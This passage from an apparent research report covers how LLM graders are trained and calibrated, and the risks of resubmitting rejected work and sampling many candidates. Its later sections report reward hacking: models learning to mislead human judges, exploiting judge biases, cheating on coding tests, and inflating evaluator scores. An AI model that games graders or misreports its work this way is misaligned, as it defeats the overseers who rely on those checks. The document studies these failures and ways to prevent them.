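Balanced data is not enough if the two verdicts receive different rewards. A reviewer can prove that a program is faulty by giving an input on which it fails, but no number of tests can prove that a program is correct in general. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a reward with this asymmetry. The model received a reward for answering "buggy" only if its example input exposed a bug, but it always received one for answering "correct", even when the program was buggy.

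The two code models produced working examples for buggy programs a little over 70% of the time before RL. If a working example earns 1 point and answering "correct" earns 0.8, a model averages about 0.7 on a buggy program by looking for the bug and 0.8 by approving it. The researchers therefore varied the ratio between these two average rewards. Half of the programs were buggy and half were correct.

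At a ratio of 0.95, both models learned to approve almost every buggy program. At a ratio of 2, they wrongly rejected 21% and 22% of the correct programs, compared with 20% and 26% before training. At a ratio of 3, they caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs but wrongly rejected 55% and 48% of the correct ones. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The false rejections at the highest ratio are surprising because the model was never rewarded for calling a correct program buggy. But correct and buggy programs look alike to the model, so training it to answer "buggy" for one kind also makes that answer more likely for the other. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 80% to 0% within 30 training steps. A reward can therefore favour the right answer on every item and still produce a grader that rejects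 too much.

### Rewards for stated probabilities

A developer can have the grader state the probability that an item is bad and then reward accurate probabilities. One common reward comes from the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the item is bad and 0 if it is good. Suppose 75% of items are bad and the grader can't tell which. It scores 0.75 on average if it always states a 100% chance that the item is bad, and 0.81 if it states 75%. This rewards the grader for reporting its uncertainty, and it can score higher by using any real evidence, but it isn't forced to read the work.

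*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that rewarding a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one should make it overconfident. It describes a reward that subtracts from that 1 or 0 the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. A correct verdict at 95% confidence then receives 0.05, and a wrong one at the same confidence receives −0.95. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as the Brier score does.

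Reliable probabilities are especially useful when a grader's output is the reward for training another model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) explains that a score of 0.8 should mean about 80% of responses with that score are correct, whichever question they answer. Otherwise, the same reward may mean different things for different questions.

The choice of formula also matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models to forecast real events using five formulas that all reward honest probabilities in theory. The model trained on the Brier score was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and the one trained on a logarithmic score had the smallest calibration error. The models differed less in overall accuracy, and these forecasting results may not apply to grading.

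Probabilities learned this way still reflect the share of bad items in the training data, so a grader trained on 75% bad items will usually overstate the risk when only 5% of incoming work is bad. The reward also does not check the grader's reasons.

### Rewards for real faults

A grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a reward based only on the verdict reinforces the faulty reasoning too. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such rewards as the dominant way to train judges that compare two answers.

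*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject invalid proofs for inadequate reasons. Experts had marked the faults in 888 proofs written by models. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% when its analysis also had to agree with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had inadequate reasons.

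One remedy is to test whether a critique is useful. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) has a model revise the work several times using the critique, and gives the critique extra reward if the revisions tend to be correct. This improved both the model's critiques and its answers. However, the method requires much more computation, and it may reward a poor critique because a strong model can fix the work anyway.

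Another remedy is to train a second model to check the critique.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes and checks mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts gave a sample of the proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw.

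The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then give its own score. Its reward was:

format reward × (1 − the difference between its score and the experts' score)

The format reward was 1 if the output had the required form and 0 otherwise. If the experts scored a proof 0, a verifier earned 1 point for also scoring it 0 and half a point for scoring it 0.5. But a verifier that gave the right score still earned the full point if it made up the fault it reported.

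Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the faults the verifier reports exist and whether they justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an entirely invented fault can now receive no reward.

With this change, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so the improvement may partly reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues do not report the verifier's false acceptance or false rejection rate.

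They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, this generator often declared its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults in them. The researchers therefore had it assess each proof after writing it, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment gets full marks if its score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves its analysis. A generator that writes a worthless proof and correctly scores it as worthless can therefore get a reward of 0.24, but it gets 0 if it scores the proof as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

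As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek automated the labelling as follows.

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
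4. If no analysis reports a real fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose eight analyses give a proof five 1s, one 0.5 and two 0s, and the rule requires two confirmed analyses. If the meta-verifier confirms the faults in both analyses that gave 0, the proof gets a 0, even though most analyses found nothing wrong. The rule suits proofs because a single real fault is enough to invalidate one. But if every analysis misses a fault, the proof is wrongly labeled 1, and training on that label would teach the next verifier to miss the fault too.

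This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks. With many attempts per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts marked these proofs, so the results are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

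### Measuring both kinds of error

Kong and colleagues provide clearer evidence about each part of the training. They started with the open model Intern-S2-Preview-35B, added one change at a time, and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of the training data. The table adds the measures of discrimination (*d′*) and threshold (*c*) used earlier.

| Grader | Catch rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | *c* |
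|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52% | 24% | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67% | 35% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reward for the analysis as well | 72% | 34% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly bad | 80% | 43% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Repaired proofs added as good examples | 77% | 19% | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Eight checks, all of which must pass the proof | 85% | 21% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort, for comparison | 80% | 37% | 1.2 | −0.3 |

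Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the model stricter. Rewarding the analysis too seems to have improved its judgement slightly, but the difference was only a few proofs. Adding more bad proofs also made the model stricter, but no better at telling good proofs from bad. Jin and Chen saw a similar change in GPT-4o when they used longer prompts.

The largest improvement came from about 1,200 repaired proofs. The researchers had models fix faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept the repairs that other strong models accepted. These repairs restored the balance of good and bad examples. They also gave the grader good and bad proofs that were otherwise similar, which made style a less useful clue. The experiment can't show how much each of these effects contributed.

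Running eight checks takes about eight times as much compute as running one. If the checks had made independent mistakes, requiring all eight to pass a proof would have raised the false rejection rate from 19% to about 81% and let through almost no bad proofs. The actual changes were much smaller, so the trained grader must make mostly the same mistakes each time.

*ProofVerifier* also made its model better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Its published figures imply that training raised the share of bad proofs the 8-billion-parameter model rejected from 44% to 57%, while the share of good proofs it rejected stayed between 9% and 10%.

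Yang, Wang and colleagues also found that the RL method itself can favour approval. Early in training, their models tended to accept proofs in a few words, whereas rejections needed long explanations. Standard GRPO divides each response's influence by its length, so each word of a short, correct approval is reinforced more strongly than each word of a long, correct rejection. Giving all words equal weight instead produced long, repetitive analyses. Mixing the two methods kept the length stable.

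They also had another model withhold the reward from analyses with obvious defects, such as loops or sudden conclusions. That model flagged only 0.6% to 2% of the analyses in one sample. But in the training failures the researchers examined, rewarding such analyses had often led to severe deterioration within 5 to 10 steps. The filter checks only writing quality, so a fluent analysis that invents a fault can still pass.

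### Effects on the model's wider behaviour

A model trained as an assistant might be agreeable when it grades. Training it to grade might also make it harsh as an assistant. The evidence on both possibilities is indirect.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI came close to testing whether assistant training makes a model agreeable. They trained one copy of a model on critiques and another on ordinary ChatGPT data, using similar amounts of training. The copy trained on critiques found more naturally occurring bugs and made fewer false claims, which shows that critique data is better for training critics. But the researchers did not compare either copy with the model before this training, so the result doesn't show that assistant training made the other copy agreeable.

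Strictness can spread within a task, as it did from buggy to correct programs in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments. That doesn't show that it spreads to other tasks.

A grader can also pass its strictness on to a model that trains on its verdicts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) taught small models to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained with that judge then abstained on 98% of new questions of this kind. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the problem.

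Mistakes about individual answers spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in a grader used for training, but that depends on where the false rejections fall. Scattered ones may do little harm, but a concentration in one category can teach a model to avoid the whole category. Developers should check the false rejection rate separately for each kind of work.

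A judge's harshness also depends on the task, as the code-review results suggested. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and one of the harshest on another. Training could make a model stricter about proofs without changing how it responds to a user's essay.

None of these experiments measured whether a model trained to reject work becomes colder, more argumentative or more likely to refuse harmless requests in ordinary conversation. A direct test would train two copies of an assistant as graders, one on balanced data and one on mostly bad work, and compare both with the original on everyday requests. These requests should include true statements and good work from users, since excessive criticism would appear there first.

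### One model or two

A developer can train one model as both assistant and grader, or train a separate grader. A separate grader limits any side effects of the training, because users never talk to it. The developer can also set the grader's rewards without changing how the assistant behaves. But the developer has to train and run two models, and the grader has to improve as the assistant's mistakes become more subtle.

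Using one model to both solve problems and check solutions is cheaper than using two, and training one skill can improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to check their own solutions also made them better at solving problems. Training them to solve problems did not make them better at checking, so a developer can't assume that a model that is better at solving problems will be a better grader.

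Results from Kong and colleagues partly support this. Across 11 models, those that wrote better proofs also tended to catch more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But some of the models that wrote the best proofs rejected too many valid ones, and proof-writing skill was only weakly related to a score that combined both kinds of error (0.21). GPT-5.5 made few reasoning or structural errors in its own proofs, yet such errors accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs it wrongly passed.

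DeepSeek first trained a separate verifier, then used it to teach the generator to assess its own proofs, and ended with one model that could both write and verify proofs. The generator's early leniency towards its own work was therefore at least partly correctable. But the correction came from a separate verifier trained on expert labels, and a model that learned only from its own verdicts would not have had it.

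A combined model may also repeat its own misunderstandings when it checks its work, as GPT-5 probably did in the tests by Pombal and colleagues. OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks. They have no clean way to measure this, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as the comparison of AI-written and human-written pull requests described earlier.

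## What happens when rejected work can be resubmitted

A false acceptance rate describes a single submission, but authors and agents can often try again after a rejection. Suppose each bad attempt has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^*n*

This comes to 27% for three attempts, 41% for five and 65% for ten. To keep the risk over ten attempts to 10%, the grader could pass only about 1% of bad work at each attempt.

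The formula assumes that the grader's errors are random. If the grader instead always passes the same 10% of bad items and always rejects the rest, the risk stays at 10% however often the author resubmits an unchanged item. Many graders probably fall between these extremes. If half of the bad items have a 20% chance of passing each time and the other half have none, the average pass rate per attempt is still 10%, but the risk that a bad item passes within ten attempts is 45%.

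Repeatable errors are therefore safer than random ones when an author resubmits the same work, but they can be much more dangerous when the author changes it. An author who discovers a kind of bad work that always passes can keep producing it.

LLM judges make many repeatable errors. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions. On average, a judge passed 51% of them. A third of the answers got past at least six of the eight judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges were equally lenient and their mistakes unrelated.

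More verdicts don't reliably help in this situation. On mathematics problems, replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter and accepted 7% more of the right answers. Iyengar shows that, on a given task, extra votes make the accepted answers more reliable only if they multiply correct acceptances by a larger factor than false ones.

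### When feedback improves the work

In the calculations so far, the work never gets better. Suppose an author starts with bad work, and each rejection leads to a successful repair with probability *r*. The grader passes 10% of bad versions, good versions stay good, and the author continues until something passes. The chance that the accepted version is bad is then:

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *r*))

If a revision succeeds 10% of the time, the accepted version is bad in 53% of cases. If it succeeds half the time, that falls to 18%. Resubmission can therefore be valuable if the feedback helps the author fix the work before a bad version is accepted.

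Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, had an AI agent revise 25 rejected and 5 borderline conference papers over five rounds. The agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, but had to keep the paper's central idea. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself. Papers improved much more when the agent received a new AI review each round than when it received the same general instruction to review its own work.

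The reviewer that guided the revisions also scored them, so the agent might have learned only how to raise that reviewer's scores. Vats and colleagues therefore also scored the revisions with a second AI reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, and those scores rose too. This is fairly good evidence that the work really improved, although the two reviewers may share some biases.

Feedback from running a program can be even more useful. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours refining programs for difficult optimisation problems, with a public evaluation after each attempt. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points, and the best model averaged 1,520.

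In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model repeatedly revised essays to raise their scores from a model evaluator. The evaluator's scores rose while human raters' scores fell. Neither model was trained during the experiment, so repeated feedback alone was enough to push up the evaluator's scores without improving the essays.

### Choosing among many candidates

A developer can also generate many candidates at once and submit one that the grader passes. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, and the grader passes 96% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes 96 correct ones and 90 incorrect ones, so only about 52% of the candidates it passes are correct.

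Iyengar gives the probability of submitting a right answer when the developer picks at random from the candidates that pass:

(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*)

Here *a* is the chance that a candidate is right and passes (0.096), *s* is the chance that it passes at all (0.186), and *n* is the number of candidates.

| Candidates | At least one is right | Submitted answer is right | Submitted answer is wrong |
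|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| 50 | 99% | 52% | 48% |

In the remaining cases, nothing passes. After about 20 candidates, generating more has almost no effect, because the success rate can't exceed *a* / *s*, the share of passed candidates that are right. A grader that passed only 1% of wrong candidates would raise this ceiling from 52% to 91%.

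Real systems reach similar ceilings. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that common ways of selecting an answer stopped improving at around 100 samples, while the chance that at least one sample was right kept rising past 95%. Iyengar reports that for Llama 3 8B on one set of mathematics problems, this chance reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

Picking the candidate with the highest score can do better than picking any that passes, but only if the highest scores are reliable. With one combined scoring system, this method was right 86% to 93% of the time on mathematics questions, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it was right about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once.

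### Limiting the number of attempts

The simplest remedy is to limit how many times an author can submit the same work. In the opening example, cutting the limit from ten attempts to three reduces the risk from 65% to 27%. A later section covers the limits that coding agents place on repeated denials.

A limit also helps because an answer that passes after many rejections is less likely to be right. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model gets half of its attempts right on the easy ones and none right on the hard ones. With the grader from the last example, the share of accepted answers that are right falls with each attempt.

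| Attempt at which an answer first passes | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 26% |

The model solves most of the easy problems early, so its later attempts are mostly on problems it can't solve. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the model should stop after three attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with real programs. They let models try up to 200 times to pass a benchmark's basic tests, then used much more thorough tests to check whether the passing programs were correct. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models, it was sometimes zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right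 one. Weak models also wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones, so in many cases no number of attempts could match a single attempt by a strong model.

A limit on resubmissions rarely blocks good work if false rejections are random and rare. With a 4% false rejection rate, three attempts are almost always enough. With a 50% rate, one good item in eight would fail all three. If the grader always rejects the same good items, extra attempts don't help, and the author needs a way to appeal to a different grader or a person.

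The number of attempts also affects how strict the grader should be. Iyengar tested this with an LLM that checked software repairs. When the coding agent made only one attempt, filtering it through the checker cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker discarded correct repairs and no second attempt could replace them. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. This policy assumes that a wrong repair is no worse than no repair, so a team that fears wrong repairs would want a filter even for one attempt.

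### Training against a grader

Training is resubmission repeated thousands of times, with a reward for whatever passes. Suppose a generator solves 30% of its problems, and the grader passes 96% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Honest attempts earn a reward 36% of the time. If one kind of bad answer always passes, producing it earns a reward every time, so training favours it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

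An early experiment showed that training a model to win human approval can make people worse at judging its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with automatic rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted the model's work on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

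| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained other models with rewards for true correctness, those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

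Researchers have since found the same pattern when model judges supply the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger judges graded the same answers but had no influence on training. The training grader's scores rose sharply, while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. Among the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science.

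With a better training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. But judges who compared the answers without a rubric still preferred the model from before training. The trained model covered more points but was less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded coverage, and a better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves out important faults.

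The gap between the scores can also widen as training continues. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model's score from the training judge climbed to 72% on a set of difficult medical questions. Its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell. If the training judge were only lenient by a fixed amount, the stronger judge's score would not have fallen.

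### Which errors do the damage

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the type of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, but false acceptances that the generator can learn to trigger can stop or reverse progress.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an otherwise perfect grader of arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. When the grader instead passed every answer with a particular superficial feature, the result depended on the feature. With one feature that was compatible with correct reasoning, accuracy levelled off too low. Another led the model to abandon its correct method, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Few answers had this second feature at the start, so a false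 acceptance rate measured before training would have given little warning.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases towards particular wording, tone, layout or self-praise. The model being trained on the judge's scores learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. It learned this sooner when the favoured feature often appeared in good answers, probably because training rewarded the two together.

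Models don't always learn to exploit a grader's repeatable errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with either a benchmark's original tests, which passed some wrong programs, or much more thorough tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow. The wrong programs contained varied, ordinary mistakes that the models already made before training, so there may have been no single trick to learn. Larger models, or models trained for longer, could still find one.

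### Remedies during training

A held-out grader, which scores the work but never supplies the reward, can show when training has stopped helping. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader, performance on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training score did not show the decline. The held-out grader must also be hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against reasoning judges produced answers that fooled the stronger held-out judge as well.

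Developers can also collect the false acceptances they discover and retrain the grader to reject them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained graders wrongly passed between 9% and 31% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also found that retraining on known weaknesses did not prevent reward hacking.

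They had more success when they updated the reward while the generator was learning. Every five steps, a separate model examined a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and looked for undesirable habits that the grader seemed to reward. A judge then subtracted points from any answer that showed one of these habits. The table compares outside benchmark scores with and without these penalties.

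| Task | Best score without penalties | Final score without penalties | Final score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Penalties gave slightly better results than the best that early stopping could have achieved without them. They require a model that can detect the bad habits. The most common habits became rarer but did not disappear.

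Another approach makes the scoring rule harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, so the generator can't rely on satisfying the same one every time. With the largest model, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

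Hiding the rule completely can deprive honest authors of useful feedback. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also hurt performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented tampering, although agents could still write code tailored to the tests.

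As a compromise, a reviewer can name the fault but keep the rest of the scoring rule private. For example, it could report that a program mishandles empty files without revealing the other inputs it checks. The written reviews in *AppliedScientist* suggest that feedback about specific weaknesses can lead to real repairs, but the experiment did not compare them with reviews that disclosed the full scoring rule. Each report still reveals something about what the grader checks, so a team that gives detailed feedback should reserve some tests for the final decision and never report on them.

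## Choosing a rejection rate and correcting for a grader's errors

How strict a grader should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an item has probability *p* of being bad. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p* times the cost of a false rejection. Rejecting is cheaper when:

*p* > cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false rejection + cost of a false acceptance)

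Suppose a reviewer checks volunteers' corrections to a project's documentation. A bad correction takes 1 minute to undo, but a false rejection wastes 9 minutes of a volunteer's time. The cut-off is 9 / (9 + 1), so the reviewer should reject a correction only if it is more than 90% likely to be bad.

In a payment system, a bug might take 19 hours to fix, while a false rejection delays a change by an hour. The cut-off is then 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. The reviewer should reject a change that has a 10% chance of being bad, even though nine out of ten such rejections will be false.

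If a person can settle the question in half an hour, the payment system needs two cut-offs for the probability that a change is bad. Below 2.6%, passing the change loses the least time on average, because 2.6% of 19 hours is half an hour. Above 50%, rejecting it loses the least time. Between the two, the team should ask the person.

### The right rate and a target rate

These cut-offs apply to single items. The share of items that a grader ends up rejecting also depends on how many bad ones arrive and how well it can tell them apart. In the signal detection model from the first section, the best threshold is:

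*c* = ln[(good share × cost of a false rejection) / (bad share × cost of a false acceptance)] / *d′*

The table applies the two cut-offs to one grader with a *d′* of 2.5.

| Bad items | Cut-off | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Share of all items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% (documentation) | 31% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% (payments) | 94% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 90% (documentation) | 65% | 2% | 33% |
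| 50% | 5% (payments) | 99% | 47% | 73% |

The right rejection rate ranges from 3% to 73% across the rows, even though the grader is equally skilled in all of them. A team can't tell whether a target of 30% is right without knowing the costs and the base rate.

A grader can also reject the right share of items but choose the wrong ones, as the quota on conference papers showed. If 300 of 1,000 items are bad, rejecting 300 at random meets a 30% target but catches only about 90 of the bad ones.

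*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives a milder case. It studies models that recommend products, films and local businesses, and uses an LLM judge to decide whether each recommended item exists in the catalogue. Compared with 201 human labels, the judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16. It was wrong about 12% of the items, but its acceptance rate was only 4 points too low because most of the errors cancelled out. Ravikumar chose this judge for its accurate acceptance rate, which is sensible for reporting how often models invent items, but a gate needs the individual verdicts to be right.

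### Getting a probability from a grader

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the items given a 20% chance of being bad really are bad. If the payment reviewer gives a change a 2% chance of being bad when the true chance is 10%, it will pass a change that it should reject.

One source of probabilities is the LLM itself, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the prompt asks only for "pass" or "reject", a developer can read off the probability of each word. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites several studies in which such probabilities were well calibrated for yes-or-no questions, but notes that they aren't available for most deployed models.

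This method works less well when the model reasons before giving its verdict. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, point out that the verdict's probability then depends on the particular argument the model wrote. After a paragraph explaining why a program is broken, "reject" may be almost certain, even if a second attempt would have argued the opposite. They therefore have the model reason and decide several times, and estimate the probability of rejection from the share of attempts that end in "reject", so 7 rejections in 10 attempts give an estimate of 70%.

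Repeated sampling takes more compute, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. It also measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that makes the same error every time will appear certain.

The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the model. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. According to research cited in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning are particularly poor at stating their confidence, and their token probabilities are usually a better guide. But the evidence is mixed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method looks better can depend on the measurement used, even for the same answers.

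A model's stated confidence can be almost useless for deciding which items to reject. Ravikumar asked four models to rate their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. Their average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across three catalogues, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%. The models seem to have rated each recommendation's general quality rather than the chance that the item existed. Discarding low-confidence recommendations changed the share of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points.

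### Recalibrating on labelled items

A developer can correct poorly calibrated scores with human labels. If a grader gives 100 labelled items a 90% chance of being bad, but only 60 of them are, the developer can treat a score of 90% as 60% from then on. With fewer labels, fitting a curve to all the scores works better. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

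In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used this approach to estimate how often an online shop's search results were relevant. They had judges choose from phrases such as "Probably" and "Almost Certain", converted the phrases to numbers, and recalibrated those numbers with isotonic regression on the labelled searches. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted a curve related to Platt scaling that can also account for features such as answer length. It brought six judges closer to human ratings on two benchmarks, and it helped even without the extra features.

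Recalibration can make a grader's scores match how often items are actually good, but it can't add information about which items are good. If good and bad items get the same scores, it can only give every item the base rate. Improving the ranking requires a better grader or a better signal, such as the model's internal activity, which *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reads with simple classifiers called linear probes.

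### When the base rate changes

Calibrated scores stop being calibrated when the share of bad items changes. If good and bad items still look the same as before, a developer can adjust the scores using odds (the probability that an item is bad divided by the probability that it is good):

new odds = old odds × (odds of bad work now / odds of bad work in the labelled items)

Suppose half of the labelled items were bad, but only 5% of incoming items are. The odds that an item is bad have fallen from 1 to 1/19, so the odds implied by each score are divided by 19. A score of 90% means odds of 9, which become 9/19, a probability of 32%. A score of 50% becomes 5%.

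The payment reviewer should still reject changes with more than a 5% chance of being bad, but that cut-off is now 50% on the old scale instead of 5%. If the reviewer kept rejecting everything above 5% on the old scale, it would reject far too many good changes.

The adjustment fails if the bad items themselves have become harder to spot, in which case the team needs new labels.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

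Many teams use a grader's pass rate to estimate what share of a model's work is good, although the grader's errors distort that rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₁ is the chance that the grader passes a good item, and *q*₀ is its catch rate. We get the formula by solving the equation for the pass rate from earlier sections for the share of good items. The denominator is Youden's *J*.

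Suppose a grader passes 90% of good items, rejects 70% of bad ones, and passes 60% of a model's answers. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. For this grader, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more than 75% are.

The correction matters most near the ends of the scale. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made the same criticism. It correctly identified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. With these figures, the formula lowers a raw matching rate of 6% to 3.3%, a reduction of almost half, but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%.

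The formula corrects the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. If the grader in the example judged 1,000 answers, it would pass 450 good ones and 150 bad ones. The formula can be used to estimate that about 500 answers are good, but not to identify which of the 600 passes are mistakes. The regression that Jain and colleagues used has the same limitation.

### How certain the corrected rate is

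The corrected rate is uncertain because the team has graded only a sample of items and has estimated both error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, their standard error is:

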